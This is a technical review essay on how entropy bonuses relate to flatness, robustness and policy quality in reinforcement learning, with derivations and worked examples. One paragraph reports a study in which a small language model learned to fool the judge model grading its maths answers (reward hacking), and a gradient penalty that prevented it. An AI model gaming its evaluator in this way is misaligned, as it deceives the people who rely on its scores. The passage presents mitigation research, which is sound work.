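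Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues report that the norm of all the weights behaves much like the product of layer norms. The norms also varied less among the ten models at a given setting if those models were trained with a bonus, except at the largest setting on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

They conclude that the norm-based measures are correlated with robustness because the two trends match across the five entropy settings, but they give no correlation coefficient. On Lorenz this is weak evidence, since any quantity that changes steadily with the entropy setting would show the same match, including the setting itself. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky results are more informative because the norms and the excess risk both reverse direction, though the largest entropy bonus may have disrupted training in a way that affected both. A better test would compare the ten models within each setting. If those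 with smaller norms were also more robust to noise, the norms would help predict robustness even among agents trained with the same entropy setting.

The rate of excess risk can also make a poor policy look good. A policy that ignores its observations has zero excess risk, however high its cost. Suppose noise raises one agent's cost from 100 to 150 and another's from 300 to 390. The second agent has the lower rate, 30% against 50%, but its cost is higher both with and without noise. The researchers plot the rate without the underlying costs, so the reader cannot tell whether the agents that look robust also control the system well.

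It is also unclear which layers the product includes. The paper describes a network with two layers of 64 units and multiplies two norms. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Policy Networks* guide, the library's default PPO network has two layers of 64 units followed by a linear layer that produces the action. If the researchers used this network and left out the final layer, their product is not an upper limit on how fast the action can change.

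### More randomness lowers the Fisher trace directly

The Fisher results have a separate problem, which follows from the formula for a normal distribution. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues do not give the following derivation. For a single action, the log probability is

log π_θ(u|x) = −(u − μ(x))² / 2σ² − log σ − ½ log 2π.

Differentiating twice with respect to the weights and changing the sign gives

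( ∇μ ∇μᵀ − (u − μ) ∇²μ ) / σ².

The average of u − μ is zero, so the second term disappears when we average over actions. This leaves

Fisher trace = E‖∇μ(x)‖² / σ²,

which is the mean squared gradient of the mean action divided by the variance. With several actions, each contributes a term of this form with its own variance.

The entropy of a normal distribution is log σ + ½ log(2πe), or about log σ + 1.42. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the entropy from 0.73 to 1.42 nats and divides the Fisher trace by four, even if the network that computes the mean doesn't change. Each additional nat of entropy divides the trace by e², or about 7.4. So a lower trace after training with an entropy bonus may show only that the policy is more random.

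A linear policy, μ(x) = θx, shows how little this has to do with noisy observations. If x² averages 1, the squared gradient with respect to θ also averages 1:

| θ | σ | Fisher trace | Change in mean action from an observation error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two policies react to the error in the same way but have different traces. The last two have the same trace, although one reacts ten times more strongly. The trace measures sensitivity to the weights, which in a linear policy depends on the size of the observations and not on the size of θ. In deeper networks, the gradient with respect to the early layers also depends on the later weights, so the trace may contain some information about sensitivity to observations.

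Whether this effect explains the experimental results depends on σ at the end of training, which Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues don't report. In Stable-Baselines3, σ starts at 1 by default. An early bonus keeps σ from shrinking at first, but σ can still shrink during the three-quarters of training without a bonus. On Lorenz, a larger final σ could by itself explain the lower traces of the most robust agents.

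If all the actions on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky share the same σ, changing it multiplies the trace in every state by the same factor. A difference in σ could therefore explain why the values are less spread out at intermediate settings. But it wouldn't change the shape of the distribution, so it can't explain the unusually heavy upper tails that Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues report for the agents with no bonus and with the largest one. In those agents, the mean action must be far more sensitive to the weights in some states than in others.

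Reporting E‖∇μ(x)‖² alongside the final σ would separate the two effects. The norm-based measures don't contain σ, so their agreement with the excess risk is better evidence than the Fisher results.

A supplementary experiment has the same weakness. It used the relative entropy between successive policies during training as a sign of how steep the optimisation landscape is. The relative entropy was highest with no bonus and the smallest bonus on Lorenz, and with no bonus and the largest bonus on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. But between two normal distributions with the same variance σ², relative entropy is (change in mean)²/2σ², so a larger σ again lowers it for the same change in mean.

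### The same behaviour from different weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh et al. (2017) raise a more general objection to measuring flatness from weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. They prove that this kind of rescaling can make any optimum with some curvature arbitrarily sharp, even though the rescaled network makes the same predictions and so generalises equally well.

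The smallest example has two weights, with μ(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x). At x = 1 and σ = 1, the measures are as follows.

| w₁, w₂ | Output | Norm of all weights | Product of layer norms | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

Rescaling a whole layer does not change the product of layer norms, because the factors cancel, but rescaling the units within a layer by different amounts can. The earlier example with factors of 10 and 0.1 has a product of 100, while a network with factors of 1 and 1 computes the same function and has a product of 1.4.

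The ReLU proof behind the objection probably doesn't apply to the networks in the experiment. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues do not name the activation function, but they say they used the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, where it is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. In a tanh network, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 changes the output at x = 1 from 0.76 to 0.10.

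An approximate version does apply when the signals are small, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For example, changing the weights from 0.1 and 1 to 0.01 and 10 changes the output by at most about 0.3% for observations between −1 and 1, but it raises the Fisher trace at x = 1 from about 1 to about 100.

Dinh and colleagues also point out that the same function can have many parametrisations, whatever activation function the network uses, and that flatness depends on which one we use. The choice of input units causes a similar problem. If a sensor reports millimetres instead of metres, the first layer needs weights a thousand times smaller to produce the same actions. The product of layer norms then falls by the same factor, but the policy is no more robust, because the sensor errors are numerically a thousand times larger.

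The measures may still be useful for comparing networks with the same architecture, inputs and training procedure, as in the chaotic-systems experiment. We have no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce the extreme rescalings in these examples. But a low value describes the weights, and we need evidence from each setting that it is also related to the policy's behaviour.

Evidence from supervised learning is mixed on whether flatter networks generalise better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some cases they prove that flatness implies good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that seek flatness. In a third group, these algorithms find networks that generalise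 well even though some of the flattest networks do not, so something other than flatness must be helping. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly.

### Entropy and the optimisation landscape

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues take the link between entropy and flatness largely from *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018). That paper examined how the expected return changes when a policy's weights move a small distance in many random directions. The weights are at a local maximum if the return falls on both sides in every direction, and in a flat region if it hardly changes.

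The first test was a 5-by-5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. Ahmed and colleagues computed the gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise. About a quarter of the random starting points still led to the smaller reward without an entropy bonus, but none did with a bonus that shrank during training.

This result complicates the idea that entropy helps by finding flat solutions. The inferior policy was already in a very flat region, where the gradient was too small for training to improve it. Adding entropy to the objective made the return increase in many directions from that point, so the region was no longer flat and training could leave it.

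For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues set the policy's randomness, σ, directly instead of using an entropy bonus, and evaluated the finished policies with σ = 0. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with more randomness earned two to eight times as much reward as those trained with σ = 0.1. On Hopper, the final solutions for σ = 0.1 also had about three times as many directions with negative curvature as those for σ = 1, which suggests that the noisier policies ended in flatter regions. On HalfCheetah, changing σ had little effect on the rewards or the landscape. Ahmed and colleagues ran only five seeds per setting and acknowledge that this limits fine comparisons.

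More randomness also allowed faster training. On Hopper and Walker2d, the best learning rate for σ = 1 was ten times that for σ = 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a change of scale, like the one that affects the Fisher trace, does not fully explain this, because the objective also changed faster at higher entropy, which rescaling alone would not produce. On Hopper, they found that the curvature fluctuated much less during training when σ was large, so a single learning rate could suit the whole run.

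When an agent acts randomly, its expected return is an average of the returns around its mean action, and averaging smooths out narrow peaks. Suppose the return is exp(−2u²), which has a peak of width 0.5 at u = 0. At a mean action of 0, the curvature of the expected return has magnitude 4 without noise, 3.8 when the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, and 0.36 when σ = 1. If the return is −u² instead, averaging subtracts σ² everywhere and leaves the curvature unchanged. The degree to which entropy flattens the landscape therefore depends on the task, which fits the difference between Hopper and HalfCheetah.

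Smoothing is a property of the noisy objective, so it can disappear when the noise is removed. Ahmed and colleagues evaluated the weights of one poor Hopper solution with different amounts of policy randomness, σ. About 84% of directions had detectable negative curvature at σ = 0, but almost none did at σ = 1. A claim that entropy leads to flat solutions therefore has to specify how random the policy was when researchers measured the flatness. For agents whose entropy bonus ended early, researchers need to check whether the solution is still flat after σ has shrunk.

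### Training for flatness directly

If flatness itself makes policies robust, an algorithm that seeks flat optima should produce robust policies without any change to the entropy bonus. Lee and Yoon (2025) tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Before each update, SAM estimates which small change to the weights would most reduce the return. It then computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. In a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, an ordinary PPO agent took the shortest path through the gap, while an agent trained with SAM kept a safer distance from the obstacles.

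They then compared PPO with and without SAM on three simulated robots, using five seeds for each. The table gives the largest curvature of the return (lower is flatter) and the share of the return lost when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions.

| Robot | Largest curvature, PPO | Largest curvature, PPO with SAM | Return lost, PPO | Return lost, PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
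| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 69% | 24% |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 54% | 39% |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 88% | 60% |

For each robot, the flatter policies lost less. SAM also helped when the robots' physics changed. Making Walker2d's torso 20% heavier cut the return from 4,957 to 782 with ordinary PPO but had almost no effect with SAM.

Across robots, however, curvature predicts little. PPO on Hopper has a flatter optimum than SAM on HalfCheetah but loses more than twice the share of its return. SAM also raised the return without noise on every robot, for example from 4,758 to 6,523 on HalfCheetah, so it probably improved training in other ways. Wen and colleagues found that such algorithms can help for reasons other than flatness. The main experiments altered actions, physics and rewards, whereas the chaotic-systems study altered observations.

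Lee and Yoon also offer a theoretical link. They call an optimum flat with radius E if the return stays exactly constant whenever the weights move by at most E. They show that the return then also stays constant when the actions change by up to some amount Δ, where

Δ ≤ ‖∇μ‖ E + O(E²).

The inequality sets only an upper limit on Δ, so a very flat optimum could still have a Δ close to zero. The idea behind it is that changing the weights also changes the actions, so a return that is robust to changes in the weights should also be robust to changes in the actions.

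In Lee and Yoon's argument, a large gradient ∇μ is an advantage because the same range of weights then covers a wider range of actions. For a given σ, however, a small Fisher trace means that ∇μ is small, so the actions hardly change when the weights do. The return can then be flat in the weights while remaining very sensitive to the actions. Suppose the return is −100u², where u is the action and θ is the policy's weight. If the policy sets u = θ, the curvature with respect to θ has magnitude 200. If it sets u = 0.01θ, the magnitude falls to 0.02, although the same noise in the action reduces the return exactly as much as before. A low Fisher trace is therefore a poor substitute for the kind of flatness in their argument.

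In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to normally distributed actions with a fixed covariance, and allow the return to fall slightly within the flat region. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in an approximate reward. If the true reward changes gradually, a sharp peak in the approximate reward is likely to be an error. Under further smoothness assumptions, they bound the chance that a policy draws two similar actions with very different approximate rewards. This bound gets weaker as the policy's noise increases, because noisier actions tend to be further from the mean. Their theory therefore supports flatness but doesn't imply that a more random policy is safer.

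In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems while a second language model judged its answers. The gradient norm rose when the first model began to fool the judge, and its true score collapsed. Penalizing the gradient norm prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues note that their theory assumes continuous actions and doesn't strictly cover text. The theory also doesn't rule out broad regions where the approximate reward is flat and wrong. A reward inferred by IRL is approximate too, so training a new agent on it carries the same risks.

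*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. It reports that SAM reduces distribution sharpening, the tendency of such training to concentrate probability on answers the model already favoured.

*SHAPO* (2026), which uses sharpness-aware training for safe exploration, describes the general problem as maximising the worst return within a neighbourhood of the policy. Lee and Yoon define that neighbourhood by the distance between weights, so rescaling a network changes which policies fall inside it. *SHAPO* notes that researchers in supervised learning have also defined neighbourhoods by how similarly two networks behave. Dinh and colleagues suggested in 2017 that flatness should depend on how much the network's behaviour changes. A neighbourhood containing every policy within a fixed relative entropy of the current one would satisfy this,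 because it stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the action probabilities unchanged. But it would still depend on σ, because a larger σ allows larger changes in the mean action within the same limit on relative entropy.

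## When the preference for entropy makes a policy robust

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, once with standard RL and once with maximum-entropy RL. They then placed an obstacle between the puck and the goal. The standard policy took the same route every time and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy took many routes, some of which still led to the goal.

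Spreading out like this improves the worst case, but not necessarily the average. Suppose three routes are equally good and an obstacle blocks one of them. An agent that always takes the same route never arrives if that route is blocked, while an agent that splits its trips evenly arrives two-thirds of the time wherever the obstacle is. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on any route, both agents arrive two-thirds of the time on average. In the experiment, the obstacle lay across the direct line to the goal, which is about the worst place for an agent that has learned the direct route.

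### When an adversary changes the reward

Eysenbach and Levine's theorems concern this worst case. Start with a single decision and α = 1. An adversary who knows the policy π replaces the reward r with another reward r′, subject to

log Σ exp( r(a) − r′(a) ) ≤ b,

where the sum runs over actions and b is the adversary's budget. The lowest expected reward that the adversary can force on the policy is

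E(r) + H(π) − b.

The relative entropy between π and the distribution proportional to exp(r − r′) is never negative, so the adversary can lower the expected reward by at most b − H(π). The adversary reaches this limit with r′(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − b, which reduces the reward most for the actions that the policy takes most often. Since b is the same for every policy, the maximum-entropy policy has the best worst case. The log-loss guarantee for forecasters rests on the same inequality.

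Theorem 4.1 extends this to whole paths by summing the constraint over time and averaging it over the states the policy visits. The permitted rewards therefore depend on the policy, and the adversary can concentrate its changes in the states the agent visits most. Eysenbach and Levine state that the worst-case return equals the maximum-entropy objective for some positive budget. The formula above gives exact equality only when b = 0, but any other fixed budget only subtracts a constant.

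The paper's simplest example is a choice between two arms of a slot machine, with rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy picks the first arm with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

| Probability of the first arm | Expected reward, original | Worst case, b = 0 | Worst case, b = log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.73 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
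| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.50 |

The maximum-entropy policy has the best worst case in both columns, but it earns 0.27 less than the deterministic policy if nobody changes the reward. With b = 0, both arms give a reward of 2.31 in its worst case, so the agent gains nothing by switching between them.

The worst case in that column exceeds the original reward because, with b = 0, no permitted reward is lower than the original for any action. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) call this an important caveat. The smallest budget that permits the original reward is log k for k actions, or log 2 here. At that budget, the worst case is the ordinary expected reward minus the policy's divergence from uniform. For the maximum-entropy policy, this is 1.73 − 0.11.

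The constraint also limits which errors the guarantee covers. With a budget of log 2 (about 0.69), the adversary can cut the first arm's reward by 0.5 only by adding at least 1.05 to the second arm's. Cutting the first reward by 0.5 without changing the second requires a budget of 0.97. The guarantee is therefore most useful when a loss on one action tends to come with a gain on another.

Whether a larger α protects against more rewards depends on how the budget b changes with α. For general α, the constraint becomes α log Σ exp((r − r′)/α) ≤ b, and the entropy in the worst-case formula gets a weight of α. Eysenbach and Levine hold b at 0 and find that raising α shrinks the set. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead set b = ε + α log k, which keeps the original reward in the set and makes the set grow with α. For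 the two arms and ε = 0.5, the adversary can cut the first arm's reward alone by 0.5 when α is close to 0, by 0.83 when α = 1, and by almost 1 when α is very large. With this budget, a large α adds protection against big errors concentrated in one place. But a larger set lowers the return that any policy can guarantee, and Eysenbach and Levine remark that a policy that is robust to everything often does nothing.

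### When an adversary changes the dynamics

An obstacle changes where actions lead, not what they are worth. For this case, Eysenbach and Levine train the agent on a different, "pessimistic" reward. If an episode has T steps and the reward r is always positive, the pessimistic reward is

(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a),

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. They measure a change in the dynamics from P to P′ by adding up

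log Σ P(s′|s, a) / P′(s′|s, a)

over the states on a path, where the sum covers all actions and next states. This number is large if the adversary makes a likely transition rare. The adversary may choose any dynamics for which its average is at most ε.

The proof turns changed dynamics into a changed reward. The expected return under P′ equals an average under P in which each path has a weight, the product of the ratios P′/P along it. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so taking logs turns these ratios into terms that add to the log reward, and the argument behind Theorem 4.1 applies. Theorem 4.2 concludes that the worst-case return under r is at least

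T exp( pessimistic return + total entropy of the actions ).

Lemma 4.3 shows that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. Eysenbach and Levine infer that a more random policy is robust to a larger set of dynamics, and that practitioners can enlarge the set by raising α.

The published bound cannot be right. If every reward is 1, the return is T under any dynamics, but the bound exceeds T whenever the policy is random. The proof leaves out the budget, which belongs inside the exponential as −ε. Ashlag and colleagues include this term in a similar bound for a different kind of entropy. Subtracting a fixed ε doesn't change which policy has the best bound, but it makes the guarantee much weaker.

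Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment has four actions, and takes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The set contains the unchanged dynamics only if ε is at least log 4, or 1.39, per step. The policy's entropy is 0.94 per step, so the value of ε that the lemma guarantees may not be enough. If ε is log 4 per step and the agent receives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, the corrected bound guarantees a return of 0.12, although the agent is certain to get 10. The shortfall grows exponentially with the policy's total divergence from uniform, so the guarantee is of little use for long tasks that require precise actions.

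The pessimistic reward also has drawbacks. Its second term and the action entropy add up to the entropy of the whole path, so the term brings back the preference for unpredictable outcomes that causal entropy avoids. Eysenbach and Levine include it because an adversary should find it harder to exploit states that are already random. They acknowledge that computing the term requires knowing the dynamics, unless the randomness is the same everywhere and the term can be dropped.

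Dividing by T also makes the reward very small. If r ranges from 1 to 100, the total pessimistic reward of an episode, excluding the entropy term, varies by at most log 100, or 4.6. Over 100 steps with four actions, the bonus for random actions can reach 139 nats. The best policy's bonus is then at most 4.6 nats below that maximum, so it acts almost at random.

In practice, people train on the ordinary reward. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the resulting agent is robust with respect to the reward whose pessimistic version is the training reward, rather than the training reward itself. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, that implied reward is proportional to exp(T × training reward), where T is the number of steps in the task. In a 100-step task, a difference of 0.1 in the training reward becomes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in the implied reward, so good worst-case performance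 on the implied task may mean little for the intended one.

Eysenbach and Levine also note that their sets differ from the ones robust control usually considers, and they don't know whether the guarantee carries over to those. They add that maximum-entropy RL is not necessarily the best robust method.

Ashlag and colleagues show that no proof could replace the bound with an exact result like the one for rewards. Suppose the worst-case return always equalled the ordinary return plus a bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. When the reward is constant, changing the dynamics has no effect on the return, so the bonus must be zero. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward too.

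### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments show more robustness than the theorems can explain. For the pushing task, Eysenbach and Levine report in their appendix that they trained both agents with the same code and varied only α, using 0.00001 for standard RL and 0.01 for maximum-entropy RL. They evaluated each agent on 100 episodes from the same starting position, and the maximum-entropy agent did better with the obstacle in place.

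In another version of the task, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents with several values of α all did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α still did well when the displacement was large. This is the clearest support for their view that robustness needs a fairly large entropy coefficient.

To test the worst case directly, the researchers used a peg-insertion task and searched for the hole displacement that most reduced each policy's performance. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still solved the task, and neither agent solved it at larger displacements.

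Adding noise to a standard policy is a simpler way to get varied behaviour than maximum-entropy training, so Eysenbach and Levine compared the two in a navigation task with a penalized region near the start. The maximum-entropy policy moved precisely past that region and then became more random, which often took it around a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. Adding constant noise let it get around, but also made it stray into the penalized region.

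They also compared maximum-entropy RL with two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, in which the agent trains against an opponent that disturbs it. They tested the policies on simulated robots with altered masses, using five seeds per method and 30 episodes per policy. Maximum-entropy RL with a large α was at least competitive with both methods. Because the other two methods used an older learning algorithm, the researchers also tried giving them larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, but on Hopper, PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for heavy robots. The results show that a simple method can be competitive with more complicated ones, but not that it is generally better.

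The test of reward robustness is less informative. On four control tasks, the researchers scored each policy under the worst-case reward r − log π, and only maximum-entropy RL did well. But the expected return under that reward is the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy, so the standard agent was scored on an objective it was not trained to maximise.

None of the dynamics tests used the pessimistic reward, so the theorem doesn't directly predict their results. A simpler explanation is that the agents had learned several ways to do the task. Neither theorem covers changes in what the agent observes, as in the noise tests that Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues ran on chaotic systems.

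### Problems that maximum-entropy RL solves exactly

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine looked for problems that the maximum-entropy policy solves exactly. In one, which they first analysed in that paper, an adversary chooses the reward from a set that doesn't depend on the policy. In the other, the agent searches for an unknown goal.

Suppose someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars, and you believe it is in the left jar with probability 0.8. You look in one jar at a time until you find it, but you choose with the same probabilities each time, whatever you found before. If you look left with probability q, the expected number of tries is

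0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q).

Suppose a cookie is hidden on the left with 80% probability and on the right otherwise, and an agent looks left with the same fixed probability on every try until it finds the cookie. An agent that always looks left never finds it if it is on the right. Looking left 80% of the time takes 2 tries on average, as does choosing either side with equal probability. The best policy is to look left two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 tries on average.

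In general, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the option is the right one. Maximum-entropy RL gives this policy if the reward for each option is half the logarithm of its probability of being right. The result extends to whole paths if some policy can produce the required distribution over them.

Randomness is useful here only because the searcher has no memory. Someone who remembers looking in the left jar will try the right one next, and needs 1.2 tries on average. The result therefore applies when the agent learns nothing from a failure or cannot change its policy between attempts.

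The example also shows why an inferred reward can be hard to interpret. An observer who applied maximum-entropy IRL to the memoryless searcher would infer that the left jar is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than the right. But the searcher wants the cookie equally in either place, and the difference reflects only a belief about where the cookie is.

Eysenbach and Levine checked both results on slot machines with five arms. In ten random search problems, maximum-entropy RL converged to the fewest possible tries. In ten adversarial problems, it converged to the best worst-case reward, while fictitious play, an established method for solving games, succeeded only when it was also given the rewards of the arms it hadn't chosen. In the search problems, they computed the reward from the true probabilities, so the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real tasks have this structure.

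They also prove a much broader claim: for any set of rewards, some single reward makes the maximum-entropy policy optimal against the worst reward in the set. The construction takes two lines. Let π* be a policy with the best worst case, and define

r(s, a) = log π*(a|s).

The maximum-entropy objective for this reward is minus the relative entropy of π from π*, summed over the path, so π = π* maximizes it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, π* plays each move a third of the time, and the reward is log ⅓ for every move.

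This construction isn't practical, because writing down the reward requires π*, which already solves the robust problem. The construction also works for any other policy, good or bad, for the same reason that AIRL's unrestricted solution can reproduce any demonstrator. It shows that maximum-entropy RL can represent robust policies, but gives no reason to expect that an ordinary reward will lead to one.

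Eysenbach and Levine offer an approximate method that doesn't need π*. It searches for a reward r* satisfying Σ exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 in every state for every reward r′ in the set. The maximum-entropy objective for r* is then a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the method alternates between improving r* and the policy. On ten problems with five arms and five possible rewards each, it reached 91% of the best worst-case reward on average, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for optimising for the lowest possible reward of each arm. But the method requires the full list of possible rewards, which the designer often lacks.

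### Randomness along one route or across many

Maximum-entropy RL found several routes in the pushing task, but an entropy bonus on actions doesn't always lead to multiple routes. Ashlag and colleagues argue that it typically spreads randomness around a single dominant path. An agent may wobble from side to side along a corridor and still have no other route when a wall blocks it. They instead reward the entropy of the distribution over states the agent visits, which encourages it to use separate routes.

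They trained agents in a small grid world and on the pushing task, with 25 seeds each. For each type of entropy, they chose the largest coefficient that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. The agents with the state-entropy bonus also had some action entropy, to stabilise training.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| Large wall in the grid | State entropy clearly best |
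| Wall between puck and goal | State entropy clearly best |
| Small obstacles scattered over the grid | Both better than no bonus, action entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random place in the grid | Action entropy better than no bonus, state entropy better still |

The results for the two walls narrow the original finding. Action entropy can help with an added obstacle, but it is a poor choice if the aim is to survive the loss of a whole route. State entropy has a practical drawback, since the agent must estimate it from many episodes. With only four episodes per estimate on the pushing task, its advantage over action entropy was no longer clear. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that task would not notice the problem.

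*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) extends the result about adversarial rewards. Many rewards in the adversary's set differ only by potential shaping, which adds the same constant to every policy's return. The paper represents each group of equivalent rewards by a single member and proves that the worst-case return stays the same. With an entropy bonus in both versions, training PPO on the representative reward instead of the original raised the return by 9–38% on eight tasks with five seeds each.

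The gain probably comes from easier training rather than a more robust objective, since both versions have the same best policy in theory. Both also used the entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't show how much entropy contributed.

In one of their tests, however, an entropy bonus didn't protect PPO or the new method from a large reward error. On Walker2d, PPO with an entropy bonus scored 2,862 after training on the correct reward. After training on rewards with random shifts that could reward walking backwards, it scored −260 under the correct reward, and the new method scored −188.

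None of these papers tested agents trained by IRL. The reward theorem applies to the inner step of fitting, but in IRL the demonstrations, not the designer, determine how random the policy is. If a driver takes one of two routes on 99% of trips and the model can tell the routes apart, the fitted policy does the same, and roadworks on the usual route would stop it 99% of the time. Dividing the fitted weights by 3 would raise the other route's share from 1% to about 18%. The policy would then cope better with roadworks, but it would no longer match the driver's feature counts.

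## When the preference for entropy selects a worse policy

Keeping several options open helps an agent when something blocks its usual route, but it can hurt when a task has only one narrow way to succeed, because acting precisely at each step gives up entropy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) constructs a small problem in which, for this reason, the optimal maximum-entropy policy favors a bad outcome over a good one.

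### A precise success against an easy failure

The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad state. In either state, the agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The agent earns the most reward by picking a negative number first and then a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

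With continuous actions, the soft value adds up exponentiated rewards over lengths of the action range. For α = 1 this gives

V(good) = log(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.609 and V(bad) = log(2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.307.

Discounting both by γ = 0.99 gives −0.603 and −0.304, which agree with the paper's appendix. Because these values differ by about 0.30, the ideal maximum-entropy policy starts with the bad half on 57% of trips. Its average undiscounted reward is −0.15 instead of 1.

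The cause is the price of precision. Keeping to a tenth of the range costs ln 10, or 2.30 nats, compared with choosing freely, while the good outcome is worth only 2 more than the bad one. The bad half therefore wins when α ln 10 exceeds 2, which happens at α ≈ 0.87. The penalty of 20 hardly matters here, because the ideal policy misses the narrow interval only about seven times in a billion. The same calculation for other values of α gives:

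| α | Chance of choosing the bad half | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.69 |
| 0.87 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 57% | −0.15 |
| 2 | 78% | −0.57 |
| 5 | 85% | −1.07 |

As α falls below the threshold, the error soon becomes negligible, because the log odds of the bad half are roughly ln 10 − 2/α. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove more generally that in discrete problems the return lost to the entropy bonus falls exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem.

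Zhang and colleagues trained two algorithms on the toy problem. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to start with negative numbers. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), with α = 1, did worse than the ideal maximum-entropy policy. Its action distribution settled around the middle of the bad half, and almost all its trips ended there.

Part of the explanation is that SAC draws its actions from a bell curve squashed into the permitted range. In the good state, nearly the whole curve has to fit inside the narrow interval, because a miss earns 21 less reward than a hit. SAC learned a standard deviation of 0.027 there, giving an entropy of −2.19, compared with −1.61 for a uniform distribution over the interval. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) Acting precisely therefore reduces entropy more for SAC than for the ideal policy. Even with the best possible bell curve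 in each state, the preference would flip at α ≈ 0.73.

The appendix gives SAC's values for the good and bad halves as −1.696 and −0.485. The accompanying means and standard deviations imply about −1.19 and −0.31, but the bad half has the higher value in both pairs. A policy that followed either pair exactly would still choose the good half on roughly a quarter of trips. The values therefore explain why SAC favoured the bad half, but not why it did so as completely as it did. The bell curve may account for the rest, since *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) points out that it has limited flexibility to represent separate groups of good actions.

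### Adding a trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a designer can add such a trap to any problem with continuous actions. The designer chooses a state s and inserts a new intermediate state before each state s′ that could follow it. In the intermediate state, one interval of actions leads on to s′ and a second interval ends the episode with a reward of the designer's choice. The soft value of the intermediate state is

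α log( |A₁| exp(Q₁/α) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/α) ),

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the lengths of the two intervals and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of acting in them. By adjusting the lengths and the final reward, the designer can set this soft value to any number.

The maximum-entropy policy at s depends on the soft values of what follows, so the designer can steer it towards any chosen distribution without changing the soft value of s. The policy in every other original state then stays the same. An agent that maximises reward alone takes the interval that leads to s′, and a small extra reward offsets the added step, so its best policy doesn't change. If the designer repeats the construction at every state, the maximum-entropy policy can match the worst policy in the original problem, even though the true optimum is as good as before.

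The theorem describes the exact solution of the maximum-entropy objective, so the result doesn't depend on poor exploration. An agent with unlimited data and perfect value estimates would still end up with the bad policy, and more training would only bring an agent closer to it.

However, the word "arbitrary" in the theorem needs qualifying. If two actions lead to the same next state, they also lead to the same intermediate state, so the construction cannot change their relative probabilities. The full claim seems to require that each action lead to a different next state.

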